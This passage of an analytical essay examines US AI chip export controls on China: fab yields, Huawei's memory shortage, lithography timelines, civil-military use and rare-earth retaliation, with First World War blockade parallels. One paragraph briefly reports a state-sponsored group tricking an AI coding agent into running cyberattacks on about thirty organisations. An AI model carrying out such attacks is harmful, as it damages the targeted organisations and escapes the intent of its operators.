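where A is the chip's area and D is the number of flaws per square centimetre. With 0.3 flaws per square centimetre, 74% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would be good, but only 17% of AI chips with an area of 6. SMIC keeps its real flaw rate secret. Designers can also save some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts. Still, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects low yields to make SMIC's newest process unsuitable for data-centre chips.

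SMIC is slow, too. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. This delays deliveries, but it probably does more harm by slowing learning. An engineer who changes one of the first steps can see the final result four times a year at TSMC but only once or twice at SMIC.

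### Huawei's output and its shortage of memory

Huawei designs Ascend, the main Chinese line of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in stock. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and some Ascend chips contain two.

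SMIC should have enough wafers for this. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of the size Huawei uses. If only 20% of them worked, 1.6 million good dies would take

1,600,000 / (80 × 0.2) = 100,000 wafers a year,

or about 8,300 a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone processors need some of that, but poor yields alone would not stop Huawei from making far more AI chips.

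HBM is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

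Huawei has announced its own HBM. The version planned for its Ascend 950PR moves up to 1.6 terabytes a second, according to *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* in Tom's Hardware. That is a third of the speed of the memory on Nvidia's H200. Speed matters because a chip generating text has to read all of a model's weights for each word. If the weights are 100 gigabytes, Huawei's memory can deliver them up to 16 times a second and the H200's up to 48 times. A data centre can serve many users with each reading, but the H200 keeps its advantage.

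The Chinese memory maker CXMT, Huawei's partner in this work, began mass production of its fifth generation of memory chips in September 2026. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, presents this as one of several national advances. The announced products were phone memory, so they show that CXMT can make better single chips but not how well it can stack them.

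### Prototypes, working chips and volume production

Haber's apparatus of 1909, the Oppau plant of 1913 and the Leuna plant of 1917 were three different achievements in nitrogen fixation. News reports about Chinese lithography often fail to distinguish between the equivalent stages.

| Stage | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | In testing at SMIC by 2025 | Early 2025 |
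| Working chips | Planned for 2027, at 28 nanometres | Official target 2028, insiders expect 2030 |
| Volume production | UBS: 2028 to 2031. AI Futures Project: 2032 to 2038 for 7-nanometre chips | UBS: unlikely before about 2036. AI Futures Project: 2037 to 2044 |

The EUV prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. Its builders bought some parts from ASML's suppliers through intermediaries and took others from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates work on copying components. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* gives the target dates in the table.

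In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), whereas ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines were fast enough for volume production. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, thinks China may publicise such prototypes partly to persuade other countries that the controls are pointless. He said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that he had yet to hear of mass production on a DUV machine China announced some years ago.

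China has made more progress with DUV. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Another Shanghai firm, Yuliangsheng, has a machine that SMIC and Huawei are testing, and Tom's Hardware compares it to an ASML model designed in 2008. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the machine has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China's best machine may therefore depend on a part that China cannot yet make or openly buy.

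The table's two forecasts for DUV disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different milestones. The investment bank UBS forecast when China could produce immersion machines in quantity, and the AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese machines would be good enough to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale.

The AI Futures Project based its dates on how long the same steps took elsewhere. ASML and its customers, for example, took 12 to 14 years to go from test machines like China's to commercial 5-nanometre chips. Adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Counting from the start of China's whole EUV effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 to 2044.

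One company's history is weak evidence. China knows which methods worked and can avoid those that failed, and AI systems can now do part of the engineering. The Chinese government is also spending heavily, with $48 billion planned for the third phase of its main chip investment fund. But imitators are not always faster. Britain took seven years to copy the Haber-Bosch process, which BASF had developed in about four.

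### How long the stocks last

Huawei's stock of processor dies lasted until SMIC could replace them, as Germany's stocks lasted until its acid plants were running in 1915. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the controls. If each of the 1.3 million chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 used two of these dies, about 300,000 were left at the start of 2026, enough for a little over two months at the 2025 rate. The stock probably lasted longer, because some chips needed only one die and SMIC was also supplying dies. By then SMIC could process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month.

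Huawei's position in memory looks much worse. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese HBM could support only about a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output. The rest has to come from stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. The next table sets Nvidia's 2026 output at 100 and assumes that it doubles every year, while Huawei's output with Chinese HBM stays at 1% of Nvidia's.

| Year | Nvidia's output | Possible with Chinese HBM | Extra needed to stay at 4% of Nvidia | Extra needed to stay at Huawei's 2026 level |
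|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2027 | 200 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2028 | 400 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 21 | 5 |

To keep its output constant, Huawei would need other memory worth 5 units, or 15 months of its 2026 production. To keep its share, it would need 21 units, or more than five years of that production. It could conceivably have the first amount but is very unlikely to have the second. These results depend on the assumed growth of Nvidia's output and on Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM, which could be far off.

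China's chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 DUV machines are probably now in use in Chinese fabs. With proper maintenance, they would last for years. If the MATCH Act ended servicing and a tenth of the machines failed each year, China would lose about 30 a year, more than the 20 it plans to build in 2027. That failure rate is an assumption, and Chinese engineers would certainly try to repair the machines themselves.

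China has no stock of EUV machines at all, so it has had to do without since 2019.

### More chips, more electricity and better algorithms

A country with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips and does about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's comparable system does about 180,000 trillion with 72 chips. Huawei's system draws nearly four times as much power, roughly 560 kilowatts against 145, and uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it generates more than twice as much as the United States.

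But using more electricity can make up for chips being inefficient, not for having too few of them. Each of those 384 chips needs its own HBM, so building bigger systems out of weaker chips makes the memory shortage worse. The same shortage will limit Huawei's planned clusters of a million processors.

Better algorithms save chips and memory alike. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China, and wrote its software to get around the slow connections. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could then match the rival's present model after

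log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

at the slow end of that range, or after about seven months at the fast end.

This is the best substitute China has, and no export control can stop it. But it does not close the gap by itself, because a company with more chips can use the same improvements. By the time the company with fewer chips matches today's model, its rival will have trained a better one.

### A standard that rises every year

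The nitric acid that German factories made in 1918 cost more than the acid they had made from Chilean nitrate in 1914, but it was just as good, and shells filled with explosive made from it did the same damage. Once the plants were running, Germany had solved the problem of replacing Chilean nitrate.

AI chips improve every year, so a replacement can work perfectly well and still be behind. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about seven times as many 16-bit operations a second as its A100 of 2020, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year. If a Chinese chip always matched the Nvidia chip of five years before, it would have about

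1 / 1.6⁵ ≈ 1/10

of the newest chip's performance, however fast Chinese engineers were improving it. Five years is also roughly how far SMIC's newest process was behind TSMC's N6 when it reached the market. To close the gap, China has to improve faster than the leaders for many years.

How much this matters depends on what the chips are for. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays has a fixed task, which takes less computing power as algorithms improve. For such uses China's position is like Germany's, and the last column of the memory table is the right one to use. A company that wants to train the best model in the world needs about as much computing power as its rivals, so its need grows with theirs.

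### Whether denial speeds up replacement

Critics say the controls are creating the industry they were supposed to hold back. IO+ (2025) called the blockade a catalyst for China's EUV project. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is plausible, because a toolmaker can't improve its machines unless a fab uses them. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine. Fabs preferred ASML's because they gave higher yields. The controls took that choice away from SMIC, which is now testing Yuliangsheng's machine.

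The flash-memory maker YMTC bought about half of its tools from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving to fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese firms' share of the market for dry etching tools rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

Defenders reply that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the controls began. It founded its first lithography company, SMEE, in 2002, launched another national programme in 2008, and made EUV a goal in 2015. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects Chinese firms to use ASML's machines to build up their own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, China would still want to replace foreign machines even if it could buy more of them.

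The dates are correct, but they also support the critics' case. SMEE had government support for two decades and never sold an advanced machine in any quantity. China had the ambition all along, but after 2020 Huawei and SMIC also needed Chinese machines. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, was founded in 2021.

A third view is that China will eventually succeed and the controls are meant to delay it. Suppose China would build its own EUV machine in 2045 if it could buy ASML's, but in 2038 under the controls. China would still go without EUV for twelve years from now, but the Netherlands would lose its power to cut China off between 2038 and 2045. The controls are therefore worthwhile if the next decade of AI matters more than having that power in a crisis in 2040.

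Of the three arguments, delay is the strongest for EUV machines, because China could not buy any and still has no working machine of its own. It is weaker for DUV machines, because the allies announced their restrictions in stages and left many machines on sale, which gave Chinese firms warning and time to stock up. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to those stockpiled machines rather than to Chinese inventions.

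Comparing Chinese fabs with each other could provide better evidence. Some can still buy immersion machines from ASML, but SMIC's advanced fabs cannot. If only the restricted fabs order Chinese machines, the controls are creating the demand. If the others order them too, government pressure or the quality of the machines is a better explanation. CSET's figures are not enough to settle this because they cover 2019 to 2024 and combine the years before and after the main controls.

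The controls mostly don't restrict photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist needed for DUV lithography, and fabs still import it from Japan. That fits the critics' view that Chinese industry advances where foreigners refuse to sell. But photoresist may just be hard to make, and China has made slow progress on lithography machines, which are under the tightest controls.

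The date when Chinese machines are first used to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale would be better evidence than any prototype of whether the controls sped up China's toolmaking. The AI Futures Project's earliest estimate is 2032. If it happens by 2029, the critics will have a much stronger case, although stolen designs or AI-assisted engineering could also explain it. If Chinese fabs still rely on old ASML machines in 2035, the critics will find it hard to argue that the controls sped anything up.

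## The line between civilian and military use of AI chips

American officials usually defend the chip controls as a way to slow China's military modernization, but most of the chips the controls block would have gone to civilian companies. Inspecting a chip does not reveal its intended use, because the same H200 can rank videos or pick military targets. The British navy likewise could not tell by inspecting a cargo of nitrate whether it was meant for explosives or fertilizer.

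### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Bradford, Li and Waxman report in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that officials also wanted to deny chips to China's surveillance systems and its broader economy. BIS restricts sales to civilians largely because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. BIS said in the Federal Register (2024) that China hoped the policy would give it a world-class military by 2049.

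From the start, the government also wanted to preserve the American lead in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks before the first controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them. That aim has become more prominent as AI systems take over parts of AI research. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the case for strict controls made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and others. They think AI systems may soon build their own successors and that the first country to reach this point could gain a decisive lead. They add that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument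 wrong.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would increase the American advantage in computing power over Chinese firms from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027.

The two aims require different rules. If the danger is weapons, it makes sense to exempt harmless civilian uses. If the aim is a lead in AI, a powerful model trained by a shopping company is as much of a problem as one trained by the army. The November 2026 rule combines both aims. BIS wrote that the computing power the rule restricts could train and run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", such as designing weapons and spying on computer networks. Almost any leading model could support such activities.

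### Why nobody can sort chips by purpose

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. The chip does the same multiplication whether the numbers represent words, products or radar echoes. An operator can switch a server from one program to another within minutes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume governments can check who is using a chip, and for what, after the sale. The controls give them no way to do this. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, memory use and power, but a count of operations does not reveal their purpose. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and processor activity, with 95% accuracy. But it only separated AI training from other computing, and nobody has systematically tested it on operators who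 disguise their work.

The finished model is even harder to control than the chip. It is a file, so a company can give the army a copy and keep using its own on a shopping site. A tonne of ammonia, by contrast, could not go into both shells and fertilizer.

### What the Chinese military buys

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. According to a summary by CSET, where the three researchers work, the PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, advise commanders and help choose targets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists ship tracking, drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes.

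A request shows what the army wanted but not whether it works, and the most secret projects are presumably missing. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon believed China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized warfare", China's term for using AI throughout its forces.

American government bodies agree that the PLA still wants American chips. The Pentagon noted in its 2025 report that the PLA relied on them, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. In November 2026 a commission that advises Congress on China found that the PLA was trying to get around the controls because chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon were still behind Nvidia's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

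Purchasing records give a better idea of the quantities. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. Reuters found that it bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $66,000 each (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026). Its cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each, under two seven-month contracts, to adapt AI models. Another institute at the university paid for access to at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

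These are small numbers, and some of the uses may be harmless. The two H200s were for the management school, and engineers simulate airflow around airliners as well as missiles. The records show that a university with military ties can get American chips, but not that those chips have improved a weapon.

### Small needs and large ones

Most of the uses in the PLA's requests need far less computing power than training a leading model does. The table gives rough estimates, assuming chips run at 40% of their top speed during training.

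| Task | Computing needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles in a drone's video | 3 × 10¹² operations a second | 0.3% of an H100's top speed |
| Adapting a small language model to military questions | 4 × 10¹⁸ operations | One H100 for about three hours |
| Running a very large open model | 1.4 terabytes of memory | Two servers with eight H200s each |
| Training a leading model | 10²⁶ operations or more | 10,000 H100s for about ten months |

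The first estimate assumes 100 billion operations for each picture and 30 pictures a second. The second is based on ChatBIT, a system that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described in 2024. They adapted a version of Meta's Llama model with 13 billion weights, using about 100,000 military dialogues. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). If each dialogue had 500 tokens, one pass through them took

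6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The third estimate uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. Its developer, Moonshot AI, announced it in July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it. At half a byte per weight, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the model, and two full servers would leave enough memory to run it.

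A government can sometimes benefit from AI-assisted cyberattacks without having its own chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, running on computers owned or used by an American company.

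Controls can therefore make it much harder to train a leading model, but they barely affect drones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes a similar point about factories. It argues that open models reduce the computing power users need, so China could build up industrial data and skills even if the controls on training worked.

The PLA copies or adapts Chinese companies' models, so it would still suffer if those companies could train only inferior ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 and the best closed models try to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, with the closed models' safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. A shortage of chips is only one possible cause of this large gap in a skill with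 obvious military value.

So the controls on large-scale training can hold back the PLA only by holding back the whole Chinese AI industry. That makes harm to civilians difficult to avoid, however carefully BIS writes the rules.

### Drawing the line by user, by performance or by country

BIS has tried to keep chips from particular users through its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and are usually refused one. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the list since 2001. It bought its H200s from a little-known local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, rather than from Nvidia. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a blacklisted supercomputing centre in Jinan has also kept getting Nvidia products.

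The list would have to be very long to work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organisations that won AI-related contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, of which 338 won more than one. The rest won one each, so BIS would often be looking for companies with no military record. State-owned arms conglomerates still received most of the money, but newer suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

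Politics can also keep a company off the list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Rhodium Group reports that Commerce then listed it on 23 November, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia.

A limit on performance is easier to apply, since a customs officer can look up a chip's score, but the score doesn't show what the chip will be used for. The drone program in the table would need a chip with a TPP of about 50, roughly a hundredth of the original limit of 4,800. A limit low enough to stop it would also cover modern smartphones, and even the actual limit covered the RTX 4090 gaming card. Military equipment also often uses old chips. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest American stealth fighter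 still has systems built around 90-nanometre chips, a type about twenty years old.

Performance limits are a sensible way to slow the training of leading models but a poor way to keep AI out of weapons.

The broadest method is to block chip exports to whole countries. The American arms embargo list has more than 20, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). An exporter does not have to guess what a buyer in Shanghai will do with the chips, but a hospital there is refused along with a missile laboratory. Under this method, Chinese companies could also still rent chips in Malaysia until November 2026.

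In January 2026 BIS relaxed the country rule for the H200 and relied instead on conditions about who could use the chips. Licensed sellers had to prevent the military and blacklisted organisations from using them, including remotely. Nine months later, Northwestern Polytechnical had two H200s. The records do not show where they came from, so they may have been smuggled rather than sold under licence. Either way, keeping a few H200s from a particular university becomes much harder once the chips are common in China.

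Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the November rule would affect China far more than adding one company to the Entity List. She is probably right, because the rule covers even Chinese companies that BIS has never heard of, but it also affects the most civilians.

### The exemption for shops and social media

The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, in an attempt to draw the line by type of business. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, but it worded the exemption to cover a kind of system rather than a kind of company. That was wise because Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run two of China's largest recommender systems and also train some of its best language models.

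Even an honest company could use the exemption to get more computing power for other work. Suppose it has 100,000 chips in China and uses 40,000 of them for recommendations. If it moves that work to rented chips in Malaysia, it can use those 40,000 to train language models. It would be obeying the rule, but it would have two-thirds more computing power for the work that BIS wanted to restrict. The Dutch food trade with Germany worked the same way.

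Monitoring would not solve this and would produce many false alarms. Suppose software could tell recommender systems from language models with 95% accuracy, and 20 of 1,000 exempt customers were cheating. The software would flag 19 of the cheaters, but also 49 honest customers.

Recommender systems are also less harmless than BIS assumes. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" as a danger in the same rule, and in 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business partly because members feared that China could influence which videos Americans saw. The exemption makes more sense as a way to spare ordinary commerce than as a judgement about risk. If BIS cares mainly about a lead in AI, the exemption is a concession, possibly a large one.

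### Harm to civilians and the cost of error

Critics object that the controls harm people with no connection to the PLA. Chinese scientists need the same chips to study proteins or the weather, and American companies lose sales. Bradford and colleagues note that the Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to contain its economy. Some American officials made that view more plausible in 2022 by mentioning the broader economy.

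Controls justified on security grounds can also affect people well outside the rival country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order concerned models rather than chips, but it shows how much harm a broad rule can do when a company has no practical way to tell its customers apart.

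Defenders of the controls reply that civilian and military work are hardly separate in China. They say that company laboratories and universities work for the PLA, and that a private company would find it hard to refuse. CSET's count of suppliers supports the first of these claims, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the PLA's own purchasing documents to argue for controls. But 1,560 suppliers are a tiny fraction of Chinese companies. The better argument is that the PLA can copy a civilian model even if the company that trained it never sought a military contract.

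Defenders also say that the two possible mistakes are unequal. Wrongly refusing a sale may delay a useful product, but wrongly allowing one could help an enemy in a war. A simple formula shows when this argument works. Refusing a type of sale does more good than harm if

p × q × H > B.

Here p is the chance that a sale leads to a serious military use, q is the chance that refusing the sale would prevent that use, H is the harm from the use, and B is the benefit that civilians lose if the sale is refused. Suppose p is 1%. If the army needs only a few chips and can easily get them elsewhere, q might be 10%, and the harm would have to be 1,000 times the civilian benefit to justify a refusal. If the sale is a cluster for training leading models, q might be 80%, and the harm would have to be only 125 times the benefit. These values are invented, but they show that the harm from mistakenly allowing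 a sale is a much better argument for controls on large clusters than for controls on single servers.

Writers on the ethics of war usually treat harm to civilians as easier to justify when it is a side effect of attacking the enemy's forces than when it is the means of weakening them. The harm is a side effect when BIS refuses to let a hospital buy chips because it cannot rule out diversion to the army, but it is the means when the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training good models so that the PLA has none to copy. The second case is harder to justify, but it is made easier to accept by the fact that the United States is declining to sell something, and that civilians can live without the newest chips, whereas Germans could not live on the official ration in 1917.

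### Who would go short first

If chips became scarcer in China, civilian companies would probably feel it long before the PLA did. The arithmetic alone suggests this. CSET found 2,857 contract awards for AI-related military work over two years. If every one of them had needed its own server with eight H200s, the total would have been

2,857 × 8 ≈ 23,000 chips,

less than a third of the 80,000 H200s that one quarter of licensed sales could have bought. Most of the contracts surely needed less, though secret projects could add a good deal. The total would be much larger if the PLA decided to train leading models itself, but it can use those of civilian companies.

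Germany's army took nitrogen from farmers by government order. The Chinese government would have the power to do the same with AI chips, by cancelling civilian orders or putting military ones first, but no public evidence shows that it has.

Civilian companies have certainly run short of AI chips. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, lowered its spending plans in November 2025, citing the supply of AI chips. Evidence on military buyers is mixed. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about twice the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H200, which suggests that it had to compete with other buyers. But if it did not share the servers it rented, it paid only about $1.60 an hour for each H200, no more than American customers commonly paid in 2025. A buyer that needs eight chips can afford a high price or find a spare server, but a company that needs 50,000 cannot.

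## Retaliation: German dyes and potash, Chinese rare earths

Britain and its allies cut Germany off from nitrate, but they bought goods from Germany that they could not easily get elsewhere. Germany had 85% of the world market in dyes and medicines in 1913, according to O'Connor's *Arsenal Of Chemistry* (2014). It also mined nearly all the world's potash, the potassium salts that farmers use as fertilizer. China is in a similar position today with the 17 metals called rare earths, and with gallium and germanium.

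### Dyes and medicines

British textile mills used about £2 million of dyes a year, at least four-fifths of them German, to colour goods worth about £200 million. Dyes were about 1% of the value of the cloth, so a tenfold rise in their price would have made the cloth about 9% more expensive, and most customers would have paid that. A mill that couldn't get a dye at any price was much worse off.

The blockade itself caused part of the shortage, because it stopped German exports, including dyes bound for the United States. Germany also restricted dye exports, and for a time released dyes to American buyers only in exchange for cotton. In March 1915 the German ambassador in Washington, Johann von Bernstorff, passed on to Berlin an estimate that a dye embargo could put 4 million Americans out of work.

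When German dyes became scarce during the First World War, textile mills used up their stocks, sold more white and pale cloth, and went back to natural dyes such as logwood. Indian farmers planted several times as much indigo as before. British firms sent coal-tar chemicals to Switzerland, and Swiss firms sent back finished dyes. Dealers in New York resold the scarcest colours for at least ten times the pre-war price.

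New factories took about three years to add much to the supply of dyes. The US Tariff Commission counted 6.6 million pounds of American-made dyes in 1914 and 46 million in 1917, not far below pre-war consumption of about 52 million. The average price rose from about 38 cents a pound to $1.26, though the mix of dyes had changed. American firms still could not make many of the colours that best resisted washing and sunlight, and they did not manage some of them until the 1920s. DuPont hired chemists away from German companies to help develop its dyes.

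Medicines followed a similar course. Hoechst held the patent on Salvarsan, the main drug for syphilis, which every army needed. The British government set the patent aside, and Burroughs Wellcome was selling its own version within about a year of the start of the war.

Germany gained very little from its control of dyes. In July 1916 the cargo submarine *Deutschland* reached Baltimore with about 160 tonnes of concentrated dyes, along with medicines, and returned with nickel, tin and rubber. This was an excellent trade for Germany, but the dyes weighed less than 1% of what American mills used in a normal year. The United States never pressed Britain hard enough to make it reopen the route.

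Germany's losses lasted much longer. In 1919 the American government sold about 4,500 seized German chemical patents to a foundation for $250,000, and from 1921 Britain admitted foreign dyes only under licence. By the mid-1920s Germany's share of world dye production had fallen to roughly half. Germany would probably have lost much of the market even if it had not withheld dyes, because the blockade forced its customers to find other suppliers.

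### Potash

Germany banned potash exports early in 1915. The American price of potassium chloride rose from about $40 a ton before the war to $400 to $500 by 1916. The high prices led Americans to extract potash from California seaweed, cement kiln dust, and brine from alkaline lakes in Nebraska. Even so, American output reached only about 55,000 tons in 1918, roughly a fifth of prewar consumption.

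Farmers mostly coped by using less potash. Many American soils held enough potassium for several harvests, although cotton and potatoes suffered on the sandy soils near the Atlantic. In 1916 the United States had less than a tenth of its usual supply and did not come close to a food crisis. Mancur Olson argued that a country can give up most uses of a good, and potash is an even better example of this than ball bearings.

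The shortage ended because Germany lost the war. France took over the potash mines of Alsace, which broke Germany's monopoly, and imports returned. The Nebraska works closed by 1921, and Antioch, a town of about two thousand people that had grown up around them, emptied. Large American mines opened only in 1931, in New Mexico, after oil drillers found potash there by chance.

### What gallium, germanium and rare earths do

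Most chips are made of silicon, but gallium compounds work better in radar, radio transmitters and the lasers that send data through glass fibre. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) finds no effective substitute for them in many military uses. Germanium is used in glass fibre, and also in night-vision lenses because it lets infrared light through.

Rare earths make the strongest permanent magnets. A magnet of neodymium, iron and boron weakens as it heats up, but replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium lets it work at higher temperatures. Electric cars, missile fins and the motors that position wafers inside lithography machines need such magnets. Yttrium oxide protects jet engine blades from heat and the walls of chip-etching chambers from corrosive gas.

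China has large deposits, but it controls a larger share of refining than of mining. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimates that China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91% and makes 94% of the main type of magnet.

The metals are hard to separate because their atoms behave almost identically. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and shakes the solution with an oily liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each step raises the ratio of one to the other by a factor of 1.5. To get from an equal mixture to 10,000 parts of one for each part of the other, the refinery needs at least

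log 10,000 / log 1.5 ≈ 23 steps.

It must then do the same for the next pair. Plants run hundreds of tanks in a row and produce a lot of acidic waste, some of it slightly radioactive. The United States led the industry until the 1980s. Chinese producers, who had lower costs and looser environmental rules, then undercut American prices, and the main American mine closed in 2002.

Gallium production is concentrated in China for another reason. Aluminium ore contains about 50 parts of gallium per million, and producers recover it from the liquid left over when they refine the ore. China refines more than half of the world's aluminium ore. Schnebele puts its share of newly produced gallium at 99%. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016. Plants outside China, Japan and Russia could still make an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States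 uses, but they were still idle more than two years after the Chinese controls began. Presumably their owners doubted that the higher prices would last.

### The first controls, on gallium and germanium

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first American AI chip controls, and banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024.

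| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, average US import price per kilogram | $365 (2023) | $580 (2025) |
| Germanium metal, average price per kilogram | $1,392 (2023) | $4,100 (2025) |
| US imports of gallium metal | 11,000 kg (2024) | 25,000 kg (2025) |
| US imports of germanium metal | 21,000 kg (2024) | 7,000 kg (2025) |

The germanium figures come from the US Geological Survey's summary *Germanium* (2026). The gallium imports are surprising, since the ban was in force until November 2025. Some gallium came from recycling, but with 99% of new production in China, much of the rest had probably passed through third countries. American consumers held only 3,400 kilograms and used about 1,600 a month, enough on the stock test to last a little over two months if nothing had arrived, but they did not run out.

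Germanium also reached buyers despite China's export ban, until China tightened enforcement. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* (2025) links that summer's price rise to Chinese action against exporters suspected of evading the ban.

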